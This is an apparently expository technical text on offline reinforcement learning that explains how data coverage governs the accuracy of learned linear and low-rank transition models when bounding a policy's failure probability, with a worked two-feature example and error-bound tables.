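# Coverage-dependent accuracy of learned low-rank and offline linear transition models

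## Transition models learned from a fixed dataset, and how coverage is measured

A transition model gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Offline reinforcement learning fits such models, or estimates of long-run reward, to offline data, which is a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state) that cannot be added to. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as typical uses. In these settings, the only available environment consists of real patients, users or students, and experimenting freely on them can do harm.

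With enough data, and under assumptions that later sections state, a fitted model is provably accurate on average over the situations that produced the data. Its accuracy in other situations depends on how much structure the system has and how well the data cover those situations.

Suppose a verifier has a fixed dataset, a class of candidate transition models, and a target policy, which is a proposed rule for choosing actions. The verifier must give an upper bound, at a confidence level such as 95%, on the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state. But a different rule, the behaviour policy, produced the data, so the target policy may spend its time in states that hardly appear in the dataset or take actions that were never recorded. A model can fit every recorded transition well and still be badly wrong about those states and actions.

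### Decision processes, values and occupancy

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), which give the chance that the next state is s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the total reward it collects on average.

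There are two conventions for time. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. Jiang and Xie let the process continue indefinitely and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount γ is below 1. Rewards more than a few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps away then contribute little, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly equivalent to H.

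A policy's failure probability can be written as a value. If the episode ends as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, with a reward of 1 on that step and 0 on all others, the total reward is 1 if the policy fails within H steps and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is therefore the probability of failure. If the reward is instead given for surviving to the end of the episode, a lower bound on the value gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Most theorems in the field concern values, so a verifier can use either reward to apply them to failure probabilities.

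The other basic object is the occupancy of a policy, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, as a probability distribution. In the discounted convention it is

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π[s_t = s, a_t = a],

where the factor (1 − γ) makes the numbers add up to one. With a fixed horizon, the occupancy is the plain average over the H steps. (The letter d without a superscript will stand for the number of features, below.) The occupancy depends on the true transition probabilities as well as on the policy. Someone who doesn't know P therefore doesn't know exactly where the target policy goes.

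Theorists usually assume that each state-action pair is drawn independently from a data distribution ρ, often the occupancy of the behaviour policy, and that the next state is then drawn from the true P(·|s,a). Real logs consist of whole trajectories, in which neighbouring transitions depend on each other, and Jiang and Xie describe independence as a standard simplification. Under this protocol, the recorded next states are unbiased evidence about P at the pairs that ρ visits, whatever the behaviour policy was. They provide no evidence about P at other pairs unless some assumption relates them to the visited pairs.

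Why the occupancy matters can be seen from a short argument. Write P̂ for the learned model, and measure its error at a pair by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P̂ and P give to any event. Now run the target policy in the true system and swap in the learned transition at a single step. The swap changes the failure probability by at most the total variation distance at the pair where it happens, averaged over the pairs that the policy reaches at that step. Swapping all H steps one after another gives

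|estimated failure probability − true failure probability| ≤ H · E_{d^π}[TV(P̂, P)].

The average on the right is over the target policy's occupancy d^π, but a learner can only control the same average over ρ. Coverage measures convert an error under ρ into an error under d^π.

### Linear and low-rank transition models

If each pair has its own next-state distribution, unrelated to the others, nothing can tie a visited pair to an unvisited one. This is the tabular case, and it is hopeless when the state space is large, because most pairs never occur in the data at all. The structure that this literature studies most is a factorisation:

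P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s') = φ_1(s,a) μ_1(s') + … + φ_d(s,a) μ_d(s').

Here φ is a feature map that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, and μ assigns d numbers to each possible next state. Jin and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear in φ and normalise the feature vectors to have length at most 1.

The factorisation is easy to interpret when the features are non-negative and sum to one, and each μ_i is a probability distribution. The next state is then drawn in two stages: first an index i with probability φ_i(s,a), then s' from μ_i. All state-action pairs mix the same d next-state distributions and differ only in the proportions. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) calls this the latent-variable representation, where the latent variable is the unobserved index i. Every transition rule trivially has such a representation, with one latent value for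 each next state, so the assumption is restrictive only when d is small.

The mixture form is less general than the factorisation, though. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for every even n there is an MDP whose factorisation needs a dimension of order n² but whose latent-variable form needs a number of latent values exponential in n. The gap arises because the factorisation allows negative entries in φ and μ and a mixture doesn't. The mixture is still a good guide for intuition, and the running example below is a mixture.

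Long-run quantities are therefore linear too. The value of taking a in s and then following π is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. That average is φ(s,a) times a fixed vector, the sum over s' of μ(s') weighted by the value of s'. So the value is linear in φ for every policy, as Jin and colleagues show. Failure probabilities are also linear in φ, so if a pair's feature vector lies halfway between those of two other pairs, its probability of failure under a given continuation also lies halfway between theirs.

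In a linear MDP, the feature map φ is known in advance and only μ is unknown. A low-rank MDP has the same structure, but φ is also unknown, and the learner has to find it in a given class of candidates. Usage varies, and Agarwal and colleagues list four other names that earlier papers gave to the low-rank MDP or a similar model, including "linear MDP". *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still uses the definition with known features.

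That paper also treats the bilinear MDP, a more restrictive case in which next states have known features of their own and only a finite matrix linking the two sets of features is unknown. In an ordinary linear MDP, μ is an arbitrary collection of measures over next states, so it can have infinitely many free parameters, as Jin and colleagues stress.

If the features are known, a verifier can look up the vector of an action that nobody ever took. Otherwise the vector must also be learned from the data, which contain no records of that action.

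Theorems about any of these models also need to assume realizability, which means that the true model is among the candidates. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, write this as P ∈ 𝓜, where 𝓜 is the class of models the learner considers. For low-rank MDPs, Agarwal and colleagues assume a class of candidate feature maps that contains the true φ and a class of candidate next-state factors that contains the true μ. The size of a finite class enters their bounds only through its logarithm, so using a large class loosens the bounds only modestly. A million candidates contribute a factor of about 14, and squaring the number of candidates doubles that factor.

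Agarwal and colleagues show that without realizability, meaning a class known to contain the true model, the low-rank assumption can't give guarantees that are independent of the number of states. Some methods don't use a transition model and require only that the target policy's value function lie in a given class. Uehara and Sun point out that realizability of the transition model is usually considered the stronger requirement.

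### Density ratios

The oldest way to measure coverage compares the target policy's occupancy with the data distribution pair by pair. Density-ratio concentrability is the largest such ratio:

C_π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / ρ(s,a),

with 0/0 counted as 0 and any positive number over 0 counted as infinite. It is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions agree. Its use is immediate. An average of any non-negative quantity under d^π is at most C_π times its average under ρ, because no pair carries more than C_π times its weight in the data. Applied to the inequality for failure probabilities, this gives an error of at most H · C_π · E_ρ[TV(P̂, P)]. If the target policy visits no pair more than four times as often as the data do, the guarantee under the data loses a factor of four at worst.

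Working with state-action pairs has a large advantage over working with whole trajectories. A verifier could avoid models altogether by reweighting the recorded episodes, multiplying each by the ratio of the target policy's action probabilities to the behaviour policy's. Jiang and Xie show that if the ratio for a single action can be as large as C_A, the weight of an H-step episode can be as large as C_A^H, and the error bound grows with the square root of that number. In their example, a system has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses each action with equal probability, while the target policy always takes the same one. A moderate dataset contains all the information needed, yet over 20 steps the episode weights reach 2^20, about a million, while the density ratio over state-action pairs is 2.

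In large state spaces, the density ratio fails because it treats two state-action pairs as unrelated even when their transition probabilities are identical. *PC-PG* (2020), on an exploration method for policy-gradient learning, gives a simple case in which the ratio is arbitrarily large because the data distribution is concentrated entirely on a single starting state, as it would be for an algorithm without a good exploratory start. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the coefficient relative to the optimal policy, and an infinite value means that consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible. That conclusion is right when nothing connects one pair to another, but if a shared feature map connects them, the data may still be quite informative about the target policy even when the density ratio is infinite.

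### The relative condition number

With features, the natural comparison is between directions in feature space. For a policy π define the second-moment matrix Σ_π = E_{d^π}[φ(s,a) φ(s,a)ᵀ], and define Σ_ρ in the same way for the data. For a vector x, the number xᵀ Σ_π x is the average of (x·φ)² under the policy, which says how strongly the policy's features point along x. The relative condition number is the largest ratio over all directions:

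κ_π = sup over x of (xᵀ Σ_π x) / (xᵀ Σ_ρ x).

This quantity is finite as long as the target policy's features have no component in a direction missing from the data. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a version with a slightly different numerator, which pairs the comparison policy's states with uniformly random actions. Uehara and Sun trace the quantity to that line of work on online learning, and later papers applied it to offline data.

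κ_π works in a bound much like the density ratio, but for errors that are linear in φ. Suppose the features are known and the learned model uses them, so that P̂(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ̂(s'). For any function f of the next state, such as the probability of failing later on, the model's error in predicting the average of f is φ(s,a)·w, where w is a fixed vector, the sum of (μ̂(s') − μ(s')) f(s') over next states. The mean squared error under the target policy is then wᵀ Σ_π w, which is at most κ_π times wᵀ Σ_ρ w, the mean squared error under the data. This inequality holds for every w, and so for any error in μ̂.

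Uehara and Sun note that the relative condition number is never larger than the density ratio. The reason takes one line. If d^π(s,a) ≤ C_π ρ(s,a) at every pair, then

xᵀ Σ_π x = Σ d^π(s,a) (x·φ(s,a))² ≤ C_π Σ ρ(s,a) (x·φ(s,a))² = C_π xᵀ Σ_ρ x

for every x, so κ_π ≤ C_π. The two coincide for one-hot features, where each pair has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Both matrices are then diagonal, with d^π(s,a) and ρ(s,a) as their entries, and the ratio is a weighted average of the numbers d^π(s,a)/ρ(s,a). The supremum puts all the weight on the largest of them, which is C_π. One-hot features describe the tabular case, so the relative condition number loses nothing there. It gains only where different pairs share directions.

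### A running example

Suppose d = 2 and the features are known. A dataset contains 1,000 transitions, 900 from state-action pairs with feature (1,0) and 100 from pairs with feature (0,1). The target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy never took, and this action has feature (0.5, 0.5) in every state.

In the mixture reading, the 900 transitions are draws from one next-state distribution, μ_1, and the 100 are draws from another, μ_2. The untried action mixes the two in equal parts. Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities that a draw from μ_1 or from μ_2 is an unsafe state. The target policy then fails at each step with probability p = (p_1 + p_2)/2, and within H steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^H. The data give information about both p_1 and p_2, even though they include no transitions from the untried action.

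The density ratio shows none of this. The data distribution gives probability zero to every pair the target policy visits, so C_π is infinite. For the relative condition number, treat the shares in the dataset as the data distribution. Σ_ρ is then the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1. The target policy has a single feature vector, and in that case the supremum works out as φᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ φ:

κ_π = 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78.

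A root-mean-square prediction error under the data can therefore grow by a factor of at most √2.78, about 1.67, under the target policy. Nearly all of the 2.78 comes from the term for the 100 transitions. Other ways of splitting the thousand give very different numbers:

| Transitions with feature (1,0) | Transitions with feature (0,1) | Density ratio | Relative condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
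| 500 | 500 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 900 | 100 | infinite | 2.78 |
| 990 | 10 | infinite | 25.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

In the last row the behaviour policy never produced a draw from μ_2, so p_2 could be anything between 0 and 1. Even with a perfect estimate of p_1, the data can narrow the per-step failure probability only to the range from p_1/2 to (p_1 + 1)/2, which has width one half.

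In this example, the verifier can compute κ_π without knowing the dynamics because the target policy has the same feature vector wherever it goes. In general, Σ_π depends on the occupancy d^π, which depends on the unknown P. Jiang and Xie make the same point about C_π, which is usually inaccessible. Low-rank MDPs add a further difficulty because Uehara and Sun define the relative condition number through the true feature map, which is also unknown. Both coefficients are useful for explaining when a method will work, but a verifier who wants to put a number on a certificate needs something computable from the data, such as the elliptical widths in the section on known features.

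### One policy, all policies, and narrower measures

Single-policy coverage, also called partial coverage, requires the coefficient to be finite, and preferably small, for one chosen comparison policy. All-policy coverage requires this for every policy under consideration. In the running example, a policy that always visits pairs with feature (0,1) has a relative condition number of 1/0.1 = 10, and no policy that mixes μ_1 and μ_2 has a larger one. The data therefore cover all such policies, though some only thinly.

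In some MDPs, no data distribution keeps the density ratio small for every policy. Jiang and Xie describe a deterministic tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own branch. Whatever the data distribution, some policy has a density ratio of at least |A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million. They also note that every low-rank MDP has some data distribution under which every policy's density ratio is at most |A|·d. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that all-policy requirements often proved too restrictive, especially in high-dimensional problems, and that later work moved to single-policy conditions.

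*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* contains a lemma that, if the set of feature vectors is compact, some distribution over at most d² pairs keeps the relative condition number κ at or below d for every policy. One can construct this distribution from the feature vectors alone, without knowing the transitions. In the running example, an even split between (1,0) and (0,1) keeps κ at or below 2 for every policy.

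The lemma helps someone who can choose which pairs to sample. The holder of a fixed dataset can't, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes offline coverage as "inherited, not constructed".

If the only aim is to estimate a single policy's value, the data may only need to cover the policy's average feature vector v = E_{d^π}[φ], which is a weaker requirement than κ_π imposes. The coefficient is then vᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ v. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the tightest coefficient known for the purpose.

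Nothing changes in the running example, because the target policy has only one feature vector. But if a policy spends half its time on pairs with feature (1,0) and half on pairs with feature (0,1), its average feature is (0.5, 0.5), so the mean-feature coefficient is again 2.78, while κ_π is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Jiang and Xie point out that mean-feature coverage supports an accurate estimate of the overall value, but a value function that is accurate state by state requires stronger coverage.

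The mean-feature guarantee also relies on Bellman completeness, which means that applying one step of the value recursion to any function in the class gives a function in the class. Linear MDPs satisfy this automatically. When only the target policy's value function is linear in the features, the right notion of coverage has been unclear, and Amortila and colleagues propose measuring coverage in the simplified dynamics the features induce. Whether the data cover a policy therefore depends on which structure the guarantee assumes.

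The next five sections give five answers to how far a guarantee extends beyond the data: average accuracy under the data distribution, error bounds at unvisited state-action pairs using known features, average error bounds using learned features, pessimistic lower bounds that need coverage of only one policy, and further data collection until every policy is covered. Each rests on different assumptions, so a stronger conclusion in one section doesn't contradict a weaker one in another.

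## Maximum-likelihood models are accurate on average under the data

On the strictest view, a learned model is reliable only where the data put weight. There is a strong case for this view. Where there are data, the guarantee requires only that the class of candidate models contain the true one, with no need for features or a limit on the number of states. No method can give a useful bound for unvisited state-action pairs unless something ties them to the visited ones.

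### The average error of the fitted model

The maximum-likelihood model P̂ is the candidate in the class 𝓜 that gives the n recorded transitions the highest probability. Agarwal and colleagues prove in an appendix that if 𝓜 is finite and contains the true P, then with probability at least 1 − δ

E_ρ[TV(P̂, P)²] ≤ 2 log(|𝓜|/δ) / n,

where the logarithm is natural. Take a million candidate models, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000. The logarithm is 16.8, so the average squared error is at most 0.0034, and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.058. The state space may be as large as one likes.

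Statisticians have long known the version for independent draws. Agarwal and colleagues adapt it to data in which each recorded pair may depend on all the earlier ones, because their algorithm chooses new data based on what it has already collected. The adapted form also applies to ordinary logs of whole trajectories. Its left-hand side sums, over the records, the expected squared error given all earlier records, so for a log it measures error at the states recorded in the log.

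The bound limits the average error and may not constrain the error at a single pair. Multiplying the bound by n gives 33.6, so a pair expected to appear 33 times in 10,000 records could have a total variation error of 1, the worst possible, without violating it. In a large state space, nearly every pair is rarer than that. For a region that holds a tenth of the data, the bound limits the root-mean-square error within the region to at most 0.18.

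### Why the proof goes through Hellinger distance

Standard results showing that every candidate's average loss on the data is close to its expected value require a bounded loss. Log-likelihood is unbounded, so these results don't support the obvious proof that the candidate with the highest likelihood on the data is nearly the best in truth. Suppose some transition has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and a candidate gives it probability zero. The total variation distance between the true and candidate distributions may be only 0.0001, but the expected log-likelihood ratio, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite.

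Taking square roots of the likelihood ratios removes the difficulty. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes. It is at most 2 and at least the squared total variation distance. The proof for independent draws is then short.

Fix a candidate M and let h² be its average squared Hellinger distance from P under ρ. If M fits the data at least as well as P, the product of the ratios M(s'|s,a)/P(s'|s,a) over all records is at least 1, and so is its square root. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the expected value of the square root. Each record contributes a factor with mean 1 − h²/2, so the chance is at most (1 − h²/2)^n ≤ exp(−n h²/2). If h² is greater than 2 log(|𝓜|/δ)/n, this is below δ/|𝓜|. Summing over all candidates, the probability that any candidate this far from P fits as well as P is at most δ. The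 maximum-likelihood model always fits at least as well as P, because P is in the class, so with probability at least 1 − δ its average squared Hellinger distance from P is at most 2 log(|𝓜|/δ)/n.

The argument uses realizability only in that last sentence, but fails without it. If P is not in 𝓜, the maximum-likelihood model may fit the data worse than P, and nothing limits its distance from P.

Agarwal and colleagues remark that their proof bounds the squared Hellinger distance and converts to total variation only at the end. The Hellinger bound is more useful for bounding the probability of a rare failure. Suppose the learned model gives probability zero to every transition from a safe state to an unsafe one. The squared Hellinger distance at a safe pair is then at least the true probability of such a transition, so this probability, averaged over the safe pairs in the data, is at most 0.0034.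 The total variation bound gives only 0.058.

### One-step errors add up over the horizon

A verifier needs the error in a failure probability over a whole episode, which the simulation lemma supplies. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. The previous section sketched the argument by swapping transitions one at a time. Writing it out gives an exact formula for the error.

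Let V̂_h(s) be the failure probability that the learned model predicts for the target policy from state s at step h, with V̂_h(s) = 1 if s is unsafe. The estimate at the start of the episode is the average of V̂_2 over next states drawn from P̂. Replace P̂ by P in this one average and record the difference. What remains is the average of V̂_2 over the states that the target policy really reaches at step 2. Do the same there, and continue to the end of the episode, where only the true failure probability is left. The recorded differences add up to

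estimated − true = Σ_h E_{d_h^π}[ Σ_{s'} (P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)) V̂_{h+1}(s') ],

where d_h^π is the distribution of the state-action pair at step h in the true system. Because V̂ lies between 0 and 1, the inner sum is at most TV(P̂, P) in absolute value. The occupancy d^π is the average of the d_h^π, so the total is at most H · E_{d^π}[TV(P̂, P)]. In the exact formula, errors of opposite sign can cancel, and the bound gives up this possibility.

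For general rewards of up to 1 per step, V̂ can be as large as H, and the bound grows with H². *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives the discounted counterpart, with a constant of 2γ/(1 − γ)², and averages over the policy's occupancy in the learned model instead of the true one. Either average works because P and P̂ play symmetric roles in the argument. The learned model's occupancy is more practical because it can be estimated by simulation, while the true occupancy is unknown. Comparing the simulated occupancy with ρ still requires an estimate of ρ, which is hard to get when the state space is large.

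Error that grows linearly with the horizon is the best one can hope for in general, according to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Lobel and Parr's example, restated for failures, shows why. In the true system the policy stays in a safe state forever, but in the learned model it enters an unsafe state with probability ε at every step. After H steps the estimated failure probability is wrong by 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is close to Hε when Hε is small.

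Lobel and Parr also prove that this example is the worst case when the one-step error is at most ε at every state. With ε = 0.058 and 20 steps, their bound is 0.70, while the linear bound is 1.16, which is useless for a probability. But maximum likelihood controls the error only on average, so their bound doesn't apply directly to a fitted model.

If better analysis can gain so little, the remaining room for improvement is in how people train the models, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes. The 2024 note on loss functions suggests that learned models have a reputation for compounding errors because the one-step losses used in practice don't control the kind of error the theory requires, and that accumulation over steps is probably not to blame. Total variation itself is hard to estimate or minimise directly, so the theory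 relies on maximum likelihood. Jiang and Xie observe that practical methods with deep networks seldom use the log-likelihood loss. A verifier who receives a model trained some other way can't assume that the bound applies to it.

### From the data distribution to the target policy

The simulation lemma involves the average error under the target policy's occupancy, and maximum likelihood bounds the average squared error under ρ. Two steps join them. A mean is at most the corresponding root mean square, and an average under d^π is at most C_π times the same average under ρ:

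E_{d^π}[TV(P̂, P)] ≤ √(E_{d^π}[TV(P̂, P)²]) ≤ √(C_π · E_ρ[TV(P̂, P)²]).

The density ratio multiplies the squared error, so the error itself grows only with its square root. Putting everything together,

|estimated − true failure probability| ≤ H · √(2 C_π log(|𝓜|/δ) / n).

The formula depends on n and C_π only through n/C_π, which acts as an effective number of records. The numbers below are for the same million models, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and an episode of 10 steps.

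| Density ratio | Bound on mean squared error under the target policy | Bound on root-mean-square error | Bound over 10 steps | Transitions needed for a bound of 0.05 over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 0.058 | 0.58 | 1.3 million |
| 25 | 0.084 | 0.29 | none below 1 | 34 million |
| infinite | none below 1 | none below 1 | none below 1 | no number suffices |

Even with perfect coverage, 10,000 transitions give a poor certificate over 10 steps. The Hellinger version gives a much tighter bound if the learned model predicts no unsafe transitions. The true failure probability is then at most H · C_π · 0.0034, which is 0.034 when C_π = 1 and 0.84 when C_π = 25.

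In the worst case behind the second row, the target policy spends all its time in a region that holds 4% of the data, or 400 records, and the fitted model has all its error there. Maximizing likelihood does not prevent this, because a model that is slightly worse on those 400 records can make up for it on the other 9,600. Without assumptions that link the region to the rest of the data, the loss of a factor of 25 comes from having only 400 relevant records.

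For many policies, though, the largest ratio is too pessimistic. The simulation lemma uses only the average error under the target policy, so the average of the squared ratio under ρ can replace the largest ratio, and Jiang and Xie note that it is never larger. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time on pairs where the ratio is 25 and otherwise visits pairs in proportion to the data. The average squared ratio is then about 1.23, so the bound on the policy's average error is 0.064, compared with 0.29 using the largest ratio.

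The bound can also remain useful when the ratio is infinite, if the infinite values come from a small part of the occupancy. The error at an uncovered pair is at most 1, so a policy that spends a fraction q of its steps on uncovered pairs adds at most H · q to the bound. With H = 10 and q = 0.001, this adds at most 0.01. Because q depends on the true dynamics, the verifier must bound it as well.

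### Coverage of every policy at once

The fitted model doesn't depend on the policy it is later used to evaluate. As Jiang and Xie point out, the guarantee therefore holds for all policies simultaneously, including any chosen after looking at the data, with no added penalty for the number of policies. Only the ratio C_π changes from one policy to the next.

This creates a problem for anyone who uses the data to choose a policy, because the choice depends on the data and its coverage is therefore unknown beforehand. Early analyses assumed that the data cover every policy that could be chosen. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to a 2003 paper by Munos and list Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 finite-sample analysis among the works that built the theory. In their simplified version, a distribution over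 state-action pairs is admissible if some policy produces it after some number of steps, and a single constant C must bound the density ratio of every admissible distribution.

Chen and Jiang prove that, under this assumption, realizability of the model class is enough for a model-based learner to find a near-optimal policy. The number of transitions required is of order C log(|𝓜|/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), where ε is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible value. Value-based methods, which fit a value function instead of a transition model, needed an additional completeness condition for the same guarantee.

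All-policy coverage is a stronger condition than many tasks need. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where the behaviour policy nearly always takes the good one. Finding a good policy from such data should be easy, but C must be large because one of the possible policies takes the bad action.

Sometimes no dataset at all can meet the requirement. In the tree mentioned in the previous section, every sequence of H actions leads to its own leaf, so there are |A|^H leaves. The weights in a data distribution add up to one, so at least one leaf has a weight of at most |A|^−H. The policy that heads for this leaf reaches it with certainty at the last step, and its density ratio at that step is at least |A|^H. (Averaging the occupancy over the H steps lowers the ratio by a factor of at most H, which matters little against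 an exponential.)

Chen and Jiang use the tree to prove that the obstacle is real and not a weakness of the analysis. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except one, which gives it with probability ½ + ε. Finding the good leaf takes on the order of |A|^H/ε² trials, even for a learner that knows the tree's transitions and can choose every action. For a verifier, the reward can be replaced by a final transition into a safe or an unsafe state. With two actions and 20 steps, a dataset of 10,000 episodes misses at least 99% of the leaves.

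So whether all-policy coverage is possible depends on the environment as well as the data. Chen and Jiang also describe a favourable case, modelled on gridworlds in which the agent sees images. There may be very many possible images, but if a small number of hidden states generates them, some data distribution has C equal to the number of hidden states times the number of actions. With 100 cells as the hidden states and four actions, C is 400.

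### Two models that the data cannot separate

The case for the strictest answer rests on an argument about pairs outside the data. Suppose the target policy always reaches a pair x = (s,a) that has probability zero under ρ. Consider two transition models, P_0 and P_1, that are identical at every pair the data can contain. At x, P_0 always leads to a safe state where the episode ends, and P_1 always leads to an unsafe one. The target policy therefore never fails under P_0 and always fails under P_1.

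The dataset has the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure that computes an upper bound on the failure probability from the data has the same output distribution in both. If the procedure is valid at the 95% level in the world of P_1, it must output 1 at least 95% of the time, because the true failure probability there is 1. It must therefore output 1 at least 95% of the time in the world of P_0, where the policy is perfectly safe. More data don't help, since new records also have the same distribution in both worlds.

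Pairs with a small positive weight behave almost the same way. If ρ gives x a weight of 1 in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 independent records misses x with probability 37%, in which case the data again give no way to tell P_0 from P_1. The chance of a miss falls below 5% once the expected number of visits reaches about three.

Chen and Jiang treat missing data as a trivial failure, because it reflects only a bad choice of data distribution, and regard the tree as the deeper result. For a verifier, missing data matters more, because the verifier didn't choose the data and this is the failure to expect. When coverage is poor, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting an interval for the policy's value instead of trying to improve the policy, and deploying nothing until more data are available.

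The argument assumes that P_0 and P_1 are both possible, which a modeller can deny. Realizability alone excludes neither, since a class can contain both, but a structural assumption may exclude one. In the running example, two linear models that agree at pairs with features (1,0) and (0,1) must also agree at the untried action, although its density ratio is infinite.

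## Known features give error bounds at state-action pairs never visited

The argument with P_0 and P_1 fails in a linear MDP whenever the feature vector of the unvisited pair is a linear combination of feature vectors in the data, as in the running example. Because all pairs share the same d measures, a transition recorded at one pair is evidence about every other pair whose feature vector points partly in the same direction. The data therefore have to cover only d directions in feature space, even if the system has infinitely many states.

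### Regression on next-state values

Suppose f is a function of the next state, such as the one that equals 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. As with values, the average of f after action a in state s is φ(s,a)·w. The vector w is the sum over next states of μ(s') f(s') and has d unknown entries. Each record i gives one noisy linear observation of w, because f(s'_i), the value at the recorded next state, equals φ_i·w plus an error with mean zero.

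This is an ordinary linear regression problem. Ridge regression picks the vector that minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the vector's squared length. The solution is

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i f(s'_i), with Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ.

The matrix Λ is n times the second-moment matrix of the recorded features, plus a ridge term λI that keeps Λ invertible even when some feature direction never occurs in the data.

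To estimate the probability of failing within several steps, the learner works backwards from the last step. The regression for that step gives an estimated failure probability for each state, which replaces f in the regression for the step before. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a procedure of this kind with λ = 1 and a separate regression for each step.

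The error bounds hold without any assumption about coverage. The system must be a linear MDP, and each recorded next state must come from the true transition probabilities at the recorded state-action pair. The data collector may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially in response to earlier outcomes.

### A bound at every pair

The error of the prediction at a pair with feature vector φ is φ·(ŵ − w). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a dot product by the product of the two lengths. Applying it after multiplying one vector by Λ^(−1/2) and the other by Λ^(1/2), which leaves the dot product unchanged, gives

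|φ·ŵ − φ·w| ≤ √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) · √((ŵ − w)ᵀ Λ (ŵ − w)).

The first factor is the elliptical width of the pair. It depends only on features, so a verifier can compute it for any pair, including one that nobody visited. The second factor is the same for all pairs. Regression theory shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a number β, called the confidence factor. When this bound holds, the prediction error is at most β times the elliptical width at every pair simultaneously.

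With one-hot features, the width of a pair that occurs N times in the data is 1/√(N + λ), the usual dependence on sample size. For other features, the width similarly shrinks with the amount of data along the direction of φ, wherever in the state space that data comes from. The width is also the posterior standard deviation of the prediction φ·w if λ = 1, the entries of w have independent standard normal priors, and the noise is normal with variance 1.

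The average squared width over the n recorded pairs is at most d/n, regardless of the number of distinct states. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, the root-mean-square width in the data is at most 0.045. Under a target policy, the average squared width is at most κ_π d/n if the data distribution is the empirical distribution of the dataset. Poor coverage therefore appears as large widths, which the verifier can compute for each pair without knowing κ_π.

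For a single function f that takes values between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the data, a standard result for ridge regression gives

β = √λ · |w| + ½ √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det Λ / λ^d)).

Jin, Yang and Wang need a larger factor because the value functions in their regressions are estimated from the same data. For rewards of up to 1 per step, K recorded episodes and failure probability ξ, they set β = c·d·H·√(log(2dHK/ξ)), where c is an unspecified constant.

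### The width at the untried action

In the running example, with its split of 900 and 100 transitions and ridge parameter 1, Λ is the diagonal matrix with entries 901 and 101. The width at the untried action, whose feature is (0.5, 0.5), is

√(0.25/901 + 0.25/101) = 0.052.

The width at the recorded pairs with feature (0,1) is 1/√101, or 0.10. The bound is therefore tighter at the untried action than at these pairs, which have 100 records, because the untried action depends only half as much on the poorly measured μ_2.

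Let f equal 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Then w = (p_1, p_2), which has length at most √2. With δ = 0.05, the formula for β gives the following bounds for the untried action.

| Transitions with feature (1,0) | Transitions with feature (0,1) | Elliptical width | Confidence factor | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.032 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.052 | 3.5 | 0.18 |
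| 990 | 10 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 | none below 1 |

Suppose that 9 of the 900 transitions and 10 of the 100 ended in an unsafe state. The regression predicts a failure probability of 0.054 per step for the untried action, and the bound puts the true value below 0.24. Much of this margin comes from the confidence factor, which allows for the worst possible noise and must hold in every direction at once. A verifier who cares only about this action can treat the two groups as separate samples and use the usual normal approximation, which gives a margin of about 0.03 instead of 0.18.

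Now suppose all 1,000 transitions have feature (1,0) and 10 of them ended in an unsafe state. The data contain no information about p_2, so the ridge penalty sets its estimate to zero. The predicted failure probability at the untried action falls to 0.005 per step, about a tenth of the earlier prediction, so the action looks safer because the relevant data are missing. The width of 0.50 shows that this prediction is unreliable, and it stays at 0.50 however many more transitions with feature (1,0) are added.

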